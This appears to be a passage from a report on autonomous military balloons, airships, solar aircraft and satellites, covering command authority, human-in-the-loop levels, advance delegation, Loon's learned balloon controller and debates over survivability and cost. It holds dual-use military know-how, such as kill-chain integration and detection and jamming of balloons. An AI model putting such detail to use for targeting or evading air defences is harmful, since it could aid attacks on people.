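# Autonomous military systems in the stratosphere and in orbit: command authority and human oversight

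## What these systems are and what it means to command them

In May 2026, soldiers from a United States Army Special Forces Group launched six small unmanned balloons during an exercise off Morocco. The balloons, a type that works at 60,000 feet (about 18 km) or higher, released attack drones. The drones hit all their targets, according to the Army's account in DVIDS's *Micro High-Altitude Balloons Soar at African Lion 26* (2026) and to Naval News' *U.S. Army Landing Craft Launches Drone-Dropping High-Altitude Balloons*.

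Such balloons are among the machines that armed forces operate, or plan to operate, above the reach of ordinary aircraft, along with airships, solar-powered aircraft and satellites. Most of these machines watch the ground or relay messages. A few carry weapons, and some planned satellites would carry missiles to shoot down other missiles. These systems are autonomous to the extent that software does work that a pilot, an analyst or a gunner would otherwise do, such as holding a position, picking out a vehicle in a radar image or choosing what to hit.

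The best-known of these systems is probably the Chinese balloon that drifted across the United States for about a week in 2023, until an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina. Trevithick (2026), in *High Altitude Balloons Are A "Game-Changing" Capability*, reported that the US Army had rushed some of its own balloons to the Middle East to support operations. Altman (2026), in *Army's Plan To Launch Hundreds Of Balloons Into Enemy Territory*, wrote that in a future war the Army would want balloons for surveillance, decoys, communications and drone attacks behind enemy lines.

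### Altitude bands

| Band | Typical height | Time aloft | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary aircraft | Up to about 15 km; airliners cruise at 10–12 km | Hours; a day or more for some large drones | Airliners, fighters, most military drones |
| Stratosphere, as armed forces use it | 18–25 km | A day to several months | Balloons, airships, solar aircraft |
| Low orbit | About 300–2,000 km | Years | Imaging satellites, large communications networks |
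| Geostationary orbit | About 35,800 km | Often 15 years or more | Missile-warning and communications satellites |

The stratosphere is the layer of air from about 10–15 km to 50 km up, so airliners sometimes fly in its lowest part. Military writers call the region from roughly 20 to 100 km "near space", though the term has no legal standing. A high-altitude platform is an unmanned balloon, airship or solar aircraft that operates in the stratosphere for days to months.

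Endurance in this band ranges from about a day to months. The small balloons that American soldiers launched from Sweden in May 2026 flew at about 60,000 to 70,000 feet, according to the U.S. Army's *Multi-Domain Command* (2026). Defence Blog's *U.S. Army experiments with high-altitude balloons over Baltic region* (2026) gives their planned flight time as 24 to 30 hours. The Lightning, a balloon from the American maker Aerostar, can stay up for as long as three days at 50,000 to 78,000 feet, according to TWZ's *Aerostar High Altitude Balloons Being Turned Into Drone Motherships*. Larger balloons and solar aircraft can stay up for weeks or months.

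Nothing stays up for long between about 50 and 150 km, because the air there is too thin to hold up a balloon or a wing but thick enough to drag a satellite down.

Height also determines how much a machine can see and for how long. From 20 km up, the horizon is about 500 km away, and a balloon can stay over one district by moving into the right winds. A satellite at 500 km has a horizon some 2,500 km away but travels at more than 7 km a second, so it stays in view from any point on the ground for less than twelve minutes at a time. A geostationary satellite orbits in step with the Earth's rotation, so it stays over one point on the equator. It is about seventy times as far from the ground as the satellite at 500 km, which makes fine detail much harder to see.

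### Command authority

Command authority is the recognised right to order forces to act, including to order or forbid the use of a weapon. It passes from a political leader down through a chain of people. In the United States, the chain runs from the president to the secretary of defense, the commander of a combatant command (a joint headquarters responsible for a region or a type of operation), the commanders of smaller units and finally the operator at a console. In China, it starts with the Central Military Commission, a body of the Communist Party and the state.

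The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on artificial intelligence in national security, defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control for a lawful purpose. On that wording, a computer can transmit or execute an order but cannot be part of the chain of command, because every member is a person.

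Commanders usually delegate only part of their authority. A general may let a battery commander return fire at once but reserve the decision on any strike near a city. Armed forces write such limits into rules of engagement, the instructions on when and against whom troops may use force.

Command authority comes from law and appointment. The Pentagon wants to bring its scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, the planned US Autonomous Warfare Command, by October 2027, but a new combatant command needs an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress does not act, the officials in charge wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." The drones would be the same in either case, but whose decisions about them count, and on what legal basis, would differ.

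The authority to act and the technical ability to do so can therefore belong to different parties. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final call to attack or abort. A commander who loses the radio connection to an armed satellite (known as lost link) still has the authority to forbid a shot but no means of doing so. A software supplier with no military authority might be able to switch off a system that troops rely on. The White House has told agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company has that ability.

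### The kill chain

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and judging the result. In American doctrine, the six steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

Suppose an army is hunting a truck that carries a missile launcher. In the find step, a radar under a balloon at 20 km detects something moving on a forest road. The army then has to fix the target, which means locating it precisely and identifying it. A satellite in low orbit photographs the spot, software compares the picture with stored images of launchers, and an analyst checks the match. The satellite soon passes over the horizon, so the balloon's radar tracks the truck as it drives on. In the targeting step, a commander decides whether the truck is a lawful target and worth attacking, and chooses a weapon, such as a rocket battery 100 km away. The battery fires. When the same satellite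 or another one next passes over, it photographs the site, and an analyst assesses whether the strike destroyed the truck and whether to attack again.

Four machines and at least three people took part, and none of them needed to be in the same place. The commander never saw the truck and decided to attack based on a radar track, a photograph some minutes old and a software match that someone else had checked. The commander had the authority to order the attack, but ordered it against the wrong vehicle if the match was wrong.

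### In, on and out of the loop

Three common phrases describe how much control a person has over the firing of a weapon. With a human in the loop, the system cannot fire until a person approves that engagement. With a human on the loop, the system can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system fires without anyone able to approve or stop the shot.

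Weapons with a human in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop differ in what happens if the operator does nothing, whether from distraction, doubt or a dead radio. With the operator in the loop, the weapon does not fire, but with the operator on the loop, it does. If the operator is out of the loop, doing nothing has no effect on whether the weapon fires.

Official American policy has its own vocabulary. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS before the policy's latest revision, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), cited as Directive 3000.09, instead uses the categories semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and autonomous weapon systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense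 Primer* (2026) matches these to in, on and out of the loop. The match is rough, because a homing missile that steers itself after launch counts as semi-autonomous, and so in the loop, provided that a person chose its target.

A single system can also have different levels of human control for different functions. For example, the flight software on a balloon carrying a radar and two attack drones may change height to catch a better wind without asking anyone. The human is then out of the loop for flying, or on the loop if a crew watches the track and can override the software. For sensing, software may mark suspicious vehicles and pass them to other units unless an analyst removes the mark, which puts the analyst on the loop. For firing, the drones may stay attached until an officer approves a particular target, which puts the officer in the loop. The same balloon could therefore be accurately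 described as autonomous and as having a human in the loop. The US government similarly wrote in a 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that the appropriate level of human judgment can differ "even across different functions in a weapon system."

Neither published account of the Morocco exercise identifies who chose the targets or approved each release, so the firing step could belong at any of the three levels.

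### Autonomous weapon systems

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The definitions here follow the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, which the White House ordered updated in June 2026. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous even with a human on the loop, meaning an operator who supervises it and can override it. Everyday usage often reserves the word for machines that nobody is watching. States have not agreed on an international definition.

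Target selection distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not, because a drone ordered to destroy any tank of that model would select the targets itself.

This definition does not depend on technical sophistication. Just Security observes that it arguably covers the Israeli Harpy, a drone of the early 1990s that detected and attacked enemy radars. A more recent case is the Russian V2U, which appeared in February 2025 and, like the Harpy, flies far below the stratosphere. Ukrainian intelligence called the V2U autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator.

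The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, which matters at high altitude because most machines there carry sensors and radios rather than weapons. Under the directive, a balloon whose software selects a truck as the target for a rocket launched from another platform is not by itself a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

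### Advance delegation

Someone who lets a weapon choose its own targets has still made a decision, but earlier and in general terms. Advance delegation is permission to use force when stated conditions hold, which a commander gives to a subordinate or builds into a machine's rules. The practice is much older than computers. A warship's captain who may shoot at an incoming missile without calling headquarters is using authority delegated in advance.

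The conditions given to a machine have to be things it can measure, such as a type of target, an area, a period of time or a number of shots. A commander might permit an armed satellite to fire at any missile that rises from one stretch of coast between midnight and six in the morning. If something rises at four, the satellite's software checks it against the conditions, but the commander made the human part of the decision hours earlier. A lieutenant with the same orders might remember that a research rocket was due to fly that night and hold fire, while the software will hold fire only if someone included research rockets in its rules.

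The Department of Defense does not use the term, but it has a similar requirement. Weapons must complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If they cannot, they must break off or get further input from the operator. A weapon that cannot meet these limits and has lost its link to the operator must therefore break off.

A commander's approval can also become outdated before the attack takes place. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander approved an attack on the formation, but it is unclear whether that approval covers a lone tank that may not have been part of it, or who would be responsible for a mistake.

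How much command a person has over such a machine depends on who decides, on what information, and with how much time to stop. The person who decides may be a president, a lieutenant or an engineer who set a threshold in the software two years before. The information may be a live picture or a symbol on a map that has already passed through several machines. A balloon that drifts for a day towards its release point leaves hours to reconsider, but a satellite meant to destroy a long-range missile while its engines burn has only three to five minutes to detect the missile, receive permission if it doesn't already have it, fire, and reach the target.

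## How balloons and solar aircraft are steered in the stratosphere

Most high-altitude balloons have no engine. Their operators can make them rise or sink, and the wind carries them sideways, so steering a balloon means finding a height where the wind blows the right way. Solar aircraft have propellers and can fly in a chosen direction, but staying up through the night takes nearly all the energy they can store.

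The most detailed public account of balloon steering is civilian. Loon, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, flew balloons carrying mobile-phone base stations over Kenya, Peru and other countries until it closed in 2021. *Loon Library* (Alexander, Alvidrez et al., 2021) explains how the balloons worked and what made them hard to run.

### Floating and changing height

A balloon rises while it weighs less than the air it displaces, and stops where the two weights are equal. At 20 km, a cubic metre of air weighs about 88 grams, compared with 1.2 kg at sea level. The same volume of helium weighs about 12 grams, so each cubic metre lifts about 76 grams. Lifting 100 kg, including the balloon's own skin, takes about 1,300 cubic metres of helium, which would fill a sphere nearly 14 m across.

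Loon's balloons held their helium in a bag inside a plastic outer skin that did not stretch. At launch the skin was floppy and the helium was a small bubble at the top. The helium expanded as the balloon climbed, until the skin was taut. From then on the balloon's size hardly changed, so its height depended on its weight. To descend, the balloon used an electric pump to force outside air into the space around the helium bag, and it sank until it reached air dense enough to support the extra weight. To climb, it released that air.

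Increasing such a balloon's total mass by 10% lowers it by about 600 m. The air pressure at the bottom of Loon's range was about twice that at the top, so a full descent required pumping in enough air to roughly double the balloon's mass. Crossing the whole range took two to four hours. The pump used a lot of energy during descent and ran on batteries at night, but climbing needed no energy. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022), which introduced a public simulator of these balloons, notes that using too much power early in the night leaves little room to manoeuvre before dawn.

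Simpler balloons vent gas to sink and drop ballast to rise, and their flights end when they run out of either. In *Skysail*, Adamkiewicz and Sushko (2026) instead hung a small wing 450 m below a balloon, where the wind differs from the wind at the balloon, and tilted it so that the airflow pushed the whole system up or down. Over 43 hours, the balloon travelled a total of 53 km up and down without using gas or ballast. How well the wing works depends on how much the two winds differ.

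### Holding a position with the wind

If the wind blows east at 18 km and west at 20 km, a balloon can stay near a town by drifting east at the lower height, climbing, drifting back west over the town, and sinking again. Real winds also differ in their north–south direction, and Loon's balloons often flew figures of eight.

The balloon has to start each change of height early because crossing its full range of heights takes about three hours. In that time, a 5 m/s wind would carry a balloon that starts above the town about 50 km away from it.

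Sometimes the wind blows the same way at every height a balloon can reach. In the tropics, winds in the stratosphere switch between mostly eastward and mostly westward in a cycle of about two years, and for part of that cycle no wind at those heights blows the opposite way. Loon's balloons then drifted out of their service area and took from one to several weeks to get back. In one simulation for southern Kenya, Alexander and colleagues assigned 30 balloons to an area that six could have covered if they had stayed still. The other balloons were on their way back, on a loop of 10,000 to 15,000 km through East Africa and over the Indian Ocean. An army that wanted constant coverage from drifting balloons would also need extra balloons to replace those on their way back.

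### Horizon and signal strength

The distance along the ground to the horizon is R·arccos(R/(R+h)), where R is the Earth's radius (6,371 km) and h is the platform's height. This distance is about 500 km for a balloon at 20 km and about 2,550 km for a satellite at 550 km. The satellite has about 25 times as much of the Earth's surface in view.

A balloon's advantage over a satellite is that it is closer to the ground. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a signal from directly overhead at 20 km arrives (550/20)², or about 750, times stronger (29 decibels) than the same signal from 550 km. The same ratio applies to signals sent up from the ground, so a balloon can pick up much fainter transmissions than a satellite with the same antenna.

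A balloon can be useful without being directly overhead. If it drifts 50 km to one side, it is 54 km from the user and its signal is about a seventh as strong as it would be from overhead, but still about 100 times stronger than the satellite's. A balloon on the horizon is about 500 km away and no longer has this advantage, and hills and buildings can block signals that arrive at such a low angle. Loon's planners assumed that each balloon would provide phone service to about 5,000 square km, a circle with a radius of only 40 km.

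### Solar aircraft

A solar aircraft's panels drive the propellers and charge the batteries by day, and the batteries drive the propellers by night. Suppose a 70 kg aircraft needs 700 watts to stay level. A 12-hour night takes 8.4 kilowatt-hours, and batteries that store 400 watt-hours per kilogram would weigh 21 kg, almost a third of the aircraft. A radar that draws 100 watts all night would need another 3 kg of batteries, and the added weight of the radar and batteries would increase the power needed to stay level. Midwinter nights at 50 degrees north last about 16 hours, so the aircraft would need a third more battery capacity and have only eight hours to charge it.

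Thin air makes this worse, because the wings have to be very large to produce enough lift. Alexander and colleagues wrote that the wing structure and batteries use nearly all of the lifting capacity, leaving "little to no weight budget for a payload." They worked for a balloon company, but the solar aircraft in service support their claim. The best-known, the Zephyr, has a 25 m wingspan and weighs only 70 kg. A newer European aircraft, the ApusNeo, has an 18 m wingspan. It flew for 29 hours over Fuerteventura and reached 47,600 feet (14.5 km), according to *Solar plane soars to 47,600 ft, on target to fly 100 hours* (Kardoudi, 2026).

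Airships get their lift from gas and use motors only to move, so they can hold a position far more closely than balloons can. An airship from the American company Sceye stayed on station for more than 88 hours in spring 2026, at times within about 1 km of its target, according to the ballooning website StratoCat (2026). Sceye (2026) reported that another of its flights lasted 30 days and went from the United States to Japan and back.

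### Why software picks the heights

A controller that decides every three minutes whether a balloon should rise, descend or stay at its altitude makes 960 choices in two days, which allows 3⁹⁶⁰ possible sequences. The best sequence depends on the wind, but few instruments measure wind in the stratosphere, so forecasts there are poor. Steering by hand would also require someone to watch every balloon day and night for months.

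At Loon, people set the goal, such as phone service over southern Kenya, and three layers of software worked out how to meet it. The top layer decided which balloon should arrive when. The middle layer used wind forecasts to map the best direction to travel from any point on Earth. The bottom layer chose a height for each balloon, and for years it did this by scoring every height the balloon could reach. A height scored well if a recent measurement had found a useful wind there. It could also score fairly well if the wind there was unknown, so the software sometimes sent a balloon there to measure it.

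Loon's flight engineers supervised the fleet around the clock and could override the software, but they mostly dealt with exceptions. In *1 Million Hours of Stratospheric Flight*, Loon's chief technology officer, Candido (2019), wrote that "this system, not humans" directed the balloons' movements. In a US Air Force research paper, *The Paradigm Shift to Effects-Based Space*, Tomme (2005) had already expected near-space crews to make only "occasional navigation inputs" and spend the rest of their time managing data.

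The supervisors were not always right to step in. Loon's software began sending balloons on zigzag courses, sometimes almost backwards, to reach better winds. The first time the staff saw this, they overrode the software. When they later let a balloon finish the manoeuvre, it set a record time from Puerto Rico to Peru. In late 2017 Candido found four balloons waiting over empty sea south of Puerto Rico and suspected a configuration error. The software had correctly predicted that the wind would turn, and the balloons got back sooner than they would have by the usual route.

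Loon marked countries it had no permission to cross as no-fly zones, and the maps steered balloons away from them. But the forecasts were poor, so Alexander and colleagues warned that balloons could still enter these zones.

### Loon's learned controller

Loon's early controllers followed hand-written rules. In 2019 the company began replacing these controllers with ones trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to increase a score. The team published the work in *Nature* in 2020, and *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes the flights.

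The controller learned from tens of millions of hours of simulated flight. The resulting neural network selected whether the balloon should go up, go down or stay, within a separate layer of safety checks. In July 2019 Loon flew one balloon with the learned controller over Peru and another nearby with the old one. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to a device on the ground throughout the test. The difference between two balloons could have been luck, so the team ran a longer test at a place over the equatorial Pacific where the old controller was known to do very well. Over 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours, the learned controller kept a group of balloons within 50 km of a fixed point more often than the old controller did, and it used less power.

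The old controller steered the balloon straight towards the centre of the circle, often overshot and had to bring it back. The learned controller let the balloon stay anywhere inside the circle, which needed less pumping.

Even so, the balloons were often out of range. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Loon's balloons spent an average of about 55% of their time within 50 km of their target, and cites earlier simulations in which success varied greatly with season and region.

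Planning from the wind forecast may work better than learning. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that needs no training. It uses the forecast to plan a series of height changes, carries out the first few, and then plans again from the balloon's new position. In Loon's public simulator, it kept balloons in range for up to 24% longer than the learned controller, or 1.8 more hours a day. That implies a rise from about 7.5 to 9.3 hours a day, so the balloons were still out of range most of the time. The planning controller also needs more computing during the flight, and the two were compared only in simulation.

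The US Army wants groups of balloons to steer themselves as a swarm. *Army Wants More Sensor-Laden Surveillance Balloons Over The Pacific* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes an Army official who called autonomous swarming the "primary goal" of a planned exercise with 100 or more balloons. Loon's top layer of software already did something similar when it timed arrivals so that one balloon took over as another drifted away. But that software ran in data centres on the ground, and balloons might lose contact with them in war.

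### Flight experience

The Zephyr, made by the Airbus subsidiary AALTO, holds the endurance record for solar aircraft. An earlier version flew for just under 26 days in 2018, according to The Engineer's *Airbus's new Zephyr aircraft makes 26-day record maiden flight*. The US Army launched another Zephyr from Arizona in June 2022. By day 36, the Army had tested its batteries, solar panels and ability to hold a position, according to Winkler (2022), in *APNT/Space CFT conducts high altitude experimentation*. FLYING's *Army’s Solar-Powered Drone Crashes After 64 Days in the Air* reported that its final descent reached 4,544 feet a minute, or about 23 m/s. The magazine Aerospace America attributed the crash to severe turbulence in a storm as the Zephyr descended into denser air.

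AALTO then rewrote the flight software to counter turbulence by moving the control surfaces and running the two propellers at different speeds. The next record flight left Kenya in February 2025, twice crossed the belt of storms near the equator, and lasted 67 days. AALTO's *Zephyr sets world record for longest continuous flight* (2025) says that the flight "terminated safely" over the Indian Ocean. Aerospace America reported that the aircraft had to ditch, for reasons the company was still investigating. Both accounts can be true, because a controlled descent into empty sea endangers no one. But AALTO had now lost two prototypes in three years and was still far from its 200-day target. *Aertec to design ‘brain’ of solar-powered Zephyr aircraft* (Triguero, October 2026) still gave the aircraft's endurance as 67 days and reported that a Spanish company would design a new flight computer for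 it.

A flight by Skydweller, a much larger solar aircraft that flies lower, ended similarly. The aircraft supplied radar tracks and video to a US Navy exercise in spring 2026 and ditched in the sea after eight days in the air, according to Skydweller Aero (2026).

Balloons have flown for longer. Loon's longest flight lasted 312 days, and a steerable balloon from the American company World View flew for 49 days in autumn 2025 before landing in Texas, according to StratoCat (2025).

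The Army's small balloons in Europe make much shorter flights. One team launched more than 50 in the year to August 2026, according to *Learning with every launch* (Connell, 2026). At an exercise in Poland that July, one group of soldiers launched the balloons while a "pilot team" at another site managed their course. Connell does not say how much of that work software did. The U.S. Army says the balloons launched from Sweden in May stayed up for about 12 hours, and that operators ended one flight early over water near the island of Gotland because of a fault. A balloon used in Army training can carry up to 50 pounds (23 kg) to 70,000 feet, its maker says. Trevithick wrote in May 2026 that the Army was still not using such balloons widely, while China uses balloons and airships extensively in the Pacific. Much less information is public about how Chinese crews steer theirs.

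### Steering and the use of force

Loon's success with automated steering is weak evidence that commanders could trust software to choose targets, which none of this steering software does. Engineers can express the goal of staying within 50 km of a point as a number and train the software on it for millions of simulated hours. A steering mistake usually leads to a detour. No comparable score exists for whether a truck is a lawful target, and nobody can undo a strike on the wrong one.

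Steering can still affect an attack because it determines when a weapon arrives. If an armed balloon waits two days for a better wind, as Loon's balloons sometimes did, the approval of its target may be out of date by the time it reaches its release point. To keep control of the firing decision, an officer has to make it after the balloon arrives, using current information about the target.

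## The case for and against a military layer in the stratosphere

Supporters of a military layer in the stratosphere expect it to give commanders some of what satellites provide, for longer at a time and for less money. Critics say the machines carry too little, depend on the weather and would not survive long against a capable enemy. Two US Air Force officers made most of these arguments in papers for the Air University in 2005 and 2006, and enough machines have flown since to check some of their predictions.

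### The Air University debate

After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American ground units complained that they had too little surveillance from above and too few radios that worked beyond the horizon. General John Jumper, the Air Force chief of staff, wanted to store small, cheap satellites and launch them when a commander needed them. Tomme, a lieutenant colonel and physicist, proposed balloons and airships instead. He argued that a commander who wants a picture or a radio link has no reason to care whether it comes from orbit. Balloons would supplement satellites by doing the local work once a war had started or was about to, which would free satellites for strategic tasks.

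Hall (2006), in *Near Space*, accepted that the idea had benefits but advised the Air Force to wait. Airships that could carry a useful set of sensors existed only as designs. He compared them with the Global Hawk, a large jet drone that flies at about 18 km and had cost up to $1.9 billion to develop. An airship posed harder engineering problems, and he expected its development to cost more than $2 billion and take almost a decade.

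Hall also doubted that more sensors would help. During the invasion, 80 coalition surveillance aircraft collected 42,000 images and 3,200 hours of video, yet analysts lost track of Iraqi irregular forces that fitted none of the patterns they knew. In one case, three aircraft or satellites photographed the same target on one day, although a picture from the previous day, which nobody had yet examined, would have been good enough. Hall thought that better training for analysts would help commanders more than a new layer of cameras.

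Hall was closer to the truth about airships, but even he was too optimistic. Tomme wrote that a platform then in development would stay on station for six months. Two decades later, Sceye's airship has stayed on station for 88 hours. Its round trip between the United States and Japan in 2026 does support the idea, raised in the debate, that crews could launch airships at home and send them to a distant war without a base nearby.

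The two officers disagreed much less about simple balloons. Hall wrote that some of the cheapest systems needed only minor changes before troops could use them. The US Army now mostly flies small balloons.

### Persistence and weather

Tomme's main argument for balloons was that they might stay overhead for weeks, while a satellite in low orbit passes over in minutes and a Global Hawk has to land after a day or so. He also expected less trouble from the weather. The military's tethered balloons, which fly low, were available less than 60% of the time because crews had to pull them down before storms. Between 65,000 and 80,000 feet (20–24 km), a balloon is above the storms, and the wind averages less than 20 miles an hour.

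A wind of 32 km an hour carries a balloon about 770 km in a day. Even after years of work on their steering, Loon's balloons were within 50 km of their targets only about half the time. In 2023 an Army official said in Army Times' *Lift off* that planning for military balloons had matured to the point that "we're getting close to station-keeping."

Every balloon, airship and solar aircraft also has to climb through the weather below and usually come back down through it. Hall warned about this, and recalled that the US Navy's airship *Akron* crashed in a storm in 1933, killing 73 crew. The Zephyr that the Army lost in 2022 was also descending through a storm. The Army chose the open Pacific for its planned mass launch of balloons partly because bad conditions might bring some down, according to Breaking Defense's *Swarming balloons* (2025).

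The Army's small balloons have so far been less persistent than Tomme hoped. Those launched from Sweden in May 2026 stayed up for at most half the planned time. Connell describes how air traffic controllers in Poland that summer expected each balloon at a set time, so a crew that found a fault during preparation had to fix it quickly or miss the slot.

An army can make up for short flights by launching more balloons, which Hall called persistence "through replenishment." If each balloon gives 12 useful hours, covering one place for a month takes 60 balloons, plus spares for those that fail or drift the wrong way. Each launch needs helium, a trained crew and suitable weather. The Army has opened a balloon course at a base in Washington State, and its students have included special forces soldiers and Air Force weather staff, according to Trevithick. Larger balloons need fewer launches. Aerostar's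 Thunderhead can stay up for 60 days or more, according to TWZ, though it also has to follow the wind.

### Cost and payload

Only the simplest balloons were cheap, according to Hall's figures. He quoted about $1,000 for a basic balloon without its payload, but $50 million for an airship, compared with $70 million for a Global Hawk.

The best recent cost figure comes from the Army's planned mass launch, which budgeted $3.5 million for about 200 balloons, or $17,500 a balloon, including whatever else the money had to cover. At that price, the 60 balloons needed for a month over one place would cost about $1 million. That is much less than the price of a large drone, but a drone can fly again the next month. Soldiers can recover a balloon's payload after an exercise, as American and Polish troops did in Poland, but they could rarely do so in enemy territory.

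Russ Van Der Werff, a vice-president at Aerostar, told TWZ that an army could afford to lose one of the company's balloons, whereas a Global Hawk or a Reaper, a smaller armed drone, represents "hundreds of millions in sunk cost." By Hall's figure, that is too much for a single Global Hawk unless it includes a share of the development cost. The comparison also leaves out payload. A Global Hawk can carry about 3,000 pounds, while Aerostar's Lightning balloon carries up to 45 pounds and its Thunderhead up to 200.

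A balloon is a bargain when a small payload is enough, such as a radio relay, a receiver for detecting enemy transmitters or an ordinary camera. The saving shrinks when the payload is expensive. Aerostar has tested its Lightning balloon with the Apollo-R, a solar-powered surveillance drone that costs more than $100,000, which may be several times the cost of the balloon.

### Closeness and exposure

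A balloon at 20 km is 20 times closer to the ground below it than a satellite at 400 km. Tomme calculated that the same lens would show detail up to 20 times finer from the balloon. Radar gains far more because both the signal and its echo weaken with distance. Echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so the same radar would get an echo 20⁴, or 160,000, times stronger from a target directly below.

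Balloons also fly below the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper part of the atmosphere. The ionosphere bends radio signals on their way to a satellite, which can cause large errors when the satellite is used to locate an enemy transmitter.

The figure of 160,000 applies only to a target directly underneath. If the target is 200 km from the balloon, the echo is 16 times stronger than it would be if the same radar were on a satellite 400 km above the target. If the target is 400 km from the balloon, the two echoes are equally strong. Some Russian air defence missiles have a range of more than 200 km, so a crew that keeps its balloon out of their reach gives up most of the advantage in signal strength.

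The clearest public test of balloons as military sensors took place during Valiant Shield 2024, an American exercise in the Pacific. SatNews' *U.S. Army launches High Altitude Balloons* (2024) reports that soldiers launched several balloons near the Mariana Islands. Trevithick reported that the balloons carried radio equipment and sensors for detecting electromagnetic signals, and were part of the kill chain when the Army fired Precision Strike Missiles, which are short-range ballistic missiles, at a moving ship. The test showed that data from a balloon can feed into a strike at sea. It is weaker evidence that the balloons were necessary, because other sensors were watching the same ship. Neither account describes anyone trying to jam the balloons or shoot them down.

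Tomme called such platforms "inherently survivable", as did Van Der Werff in 2026. Tomme argued first that balloons are hard to find. Their radar echo is about as large as a small bird's, and they move so slowly that a radar built to ignore drifting clutter may ignore them too. He also thought that few missiles were designed to reach above 80,000 feet, and that a balloon is hard to bring down even when hit. The gas inside is at almost the same pressure as the air outside, so it leaks slowly through small holes. In 1998 Canadian fighters fired about 1,000 cannon shells at a runaway scientific balloon 100 m across, and it flew on for six days.

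Hall replied that sunlight heats an airship's skin, which makes it visible to infrared sensors, and that any platform's radio transmissions can reveal its location. He listed four types of Russian missile that could reach 65,000 feet. Tomme had conceded that the payload was easier to destroy than the balloon and that the payload's transmissions could guide a missile to it.

The evidence on height now favours Hall. The Army's small balloons and both Aerostar models normally fly below the height at which Tomme thought missiles became rare, and mostly within reach of the missiles on Hall's list. Van Der Werff's statement that the balloons operate above the usual reach of air defences is therefore doubtful for Russian or Chinese defences. An American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon with a missile in 2023, though that balloon was far larger than the Army's and easier to find.

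A balloon's better defence is its low cost. Tomme pointed out that even an old anti-aircraft missile costs more than a simple balloon. A modern long-range missile can cost more than $1 million, so an enemy who fires one at every $17,500 balloon will spend far more than the balloons cost and soon run short of missiles. But the enemy may not need to shoot, because jamming a balloon's radio link can make it useless for much less money.

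### Flying over other countries

Satellites can legally pass over any country, but balloons need permission, so Tomme recommended satellites for missions that require freedom to fly over other states. A stratospheric layer therefore adds least in peacetime, when governments most want to know what is happening inside a rival's borders.

Even flights over allied countries require negotiation. The Army coordinated its Baltic launches with NATO allies and host-country authorities, according to *Army, allies test emerging aerial tech in Baltic Region* (Connell, 2026). In Poland, an American balloon operator called airspace coordination "a major priority".

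A balloon in friendly airspace can look sideways into the next country, but trees and buildings hide some of the ground within its horizon. From 20 km up, a vehicle 100 km away is only about 11 degrees below the horizontal. At that angle, a row of trees 20 m tall hides the ground for 100 m behind it. A truck on a forest road or parked behind a warehouse would often be out of sight. Radio signals are easier to pick up from the side, which may be one reason the Army's plans include so many signal receivers.

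### Backup for satellites

An enemy could jam or destroy some of the satellites that American forces rely on for communication, navigation and surveillance. Andrew Evans, who directs strategy for the Army's intelligence staff, told Breaking Defense in 2025 that balloons could allow the "rapid reconstitution" of these services. An Army space officer, Colonel Donald Brooks, made the same case in Breaking Defense's *Army eyes balloon motherships to drop ‘lethal and non-lethal’ drones* (2024). Hall had already described Air Force tests in which a balloon relay extended the range of ground troops' radios from line of sight to 400 miles (640 km).

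But many of the balloons themselves depend on satellites. In May 2026, Trevithick reported, an Army contracting office in Hawaii asked companies for information on 15 balloons and 15 equipment frames to hang below them. Each frame was to have Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Eight would also have a radio that can connect directly to other radios, but the other seven would have only Starlink. If the service failed, the balloons carrying those seven would drift on without sending data or receiving orders. The office was only researching the market and might not buy any of this equipment, but its list shows what Army users thought they needed.

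Balloons also use satellite navigation. Without it, a balloon's operators may not know where it is, and its onboard software cannot work out the map coordinates of a vehicle in an image accurately enough for a strike. For the Morocco exercise in 2026, the team added a second GPS receiver to each balloon to track where it came down, according to DVIDS. The second receiver is a backup if the first one breaks, but both depend on GPS signals.

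A real backup needs its own network. Aerostar told TWZ that its balloons can pass data to each other over more than 100 miles (160 km) at up to 40 megabits a second, enough for several video streams. At 100 miles a link, sending a message 1,000 miles takes nine balloons between the sender and the receiver. If one drifts out of place, the chain may break unless spare balloons are close enough to fill the gap.

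Balloons could replace some satellite services over one region for a limited time, if crews prepared the network before they lost the satellites. They cannot provide the worldwide coverage that missile warning requires. Communication matters most for an armed balloon, because an officer who depends on Starlink to cancel an attack cannot cancel it when the link fails.

### Attacks from balloons

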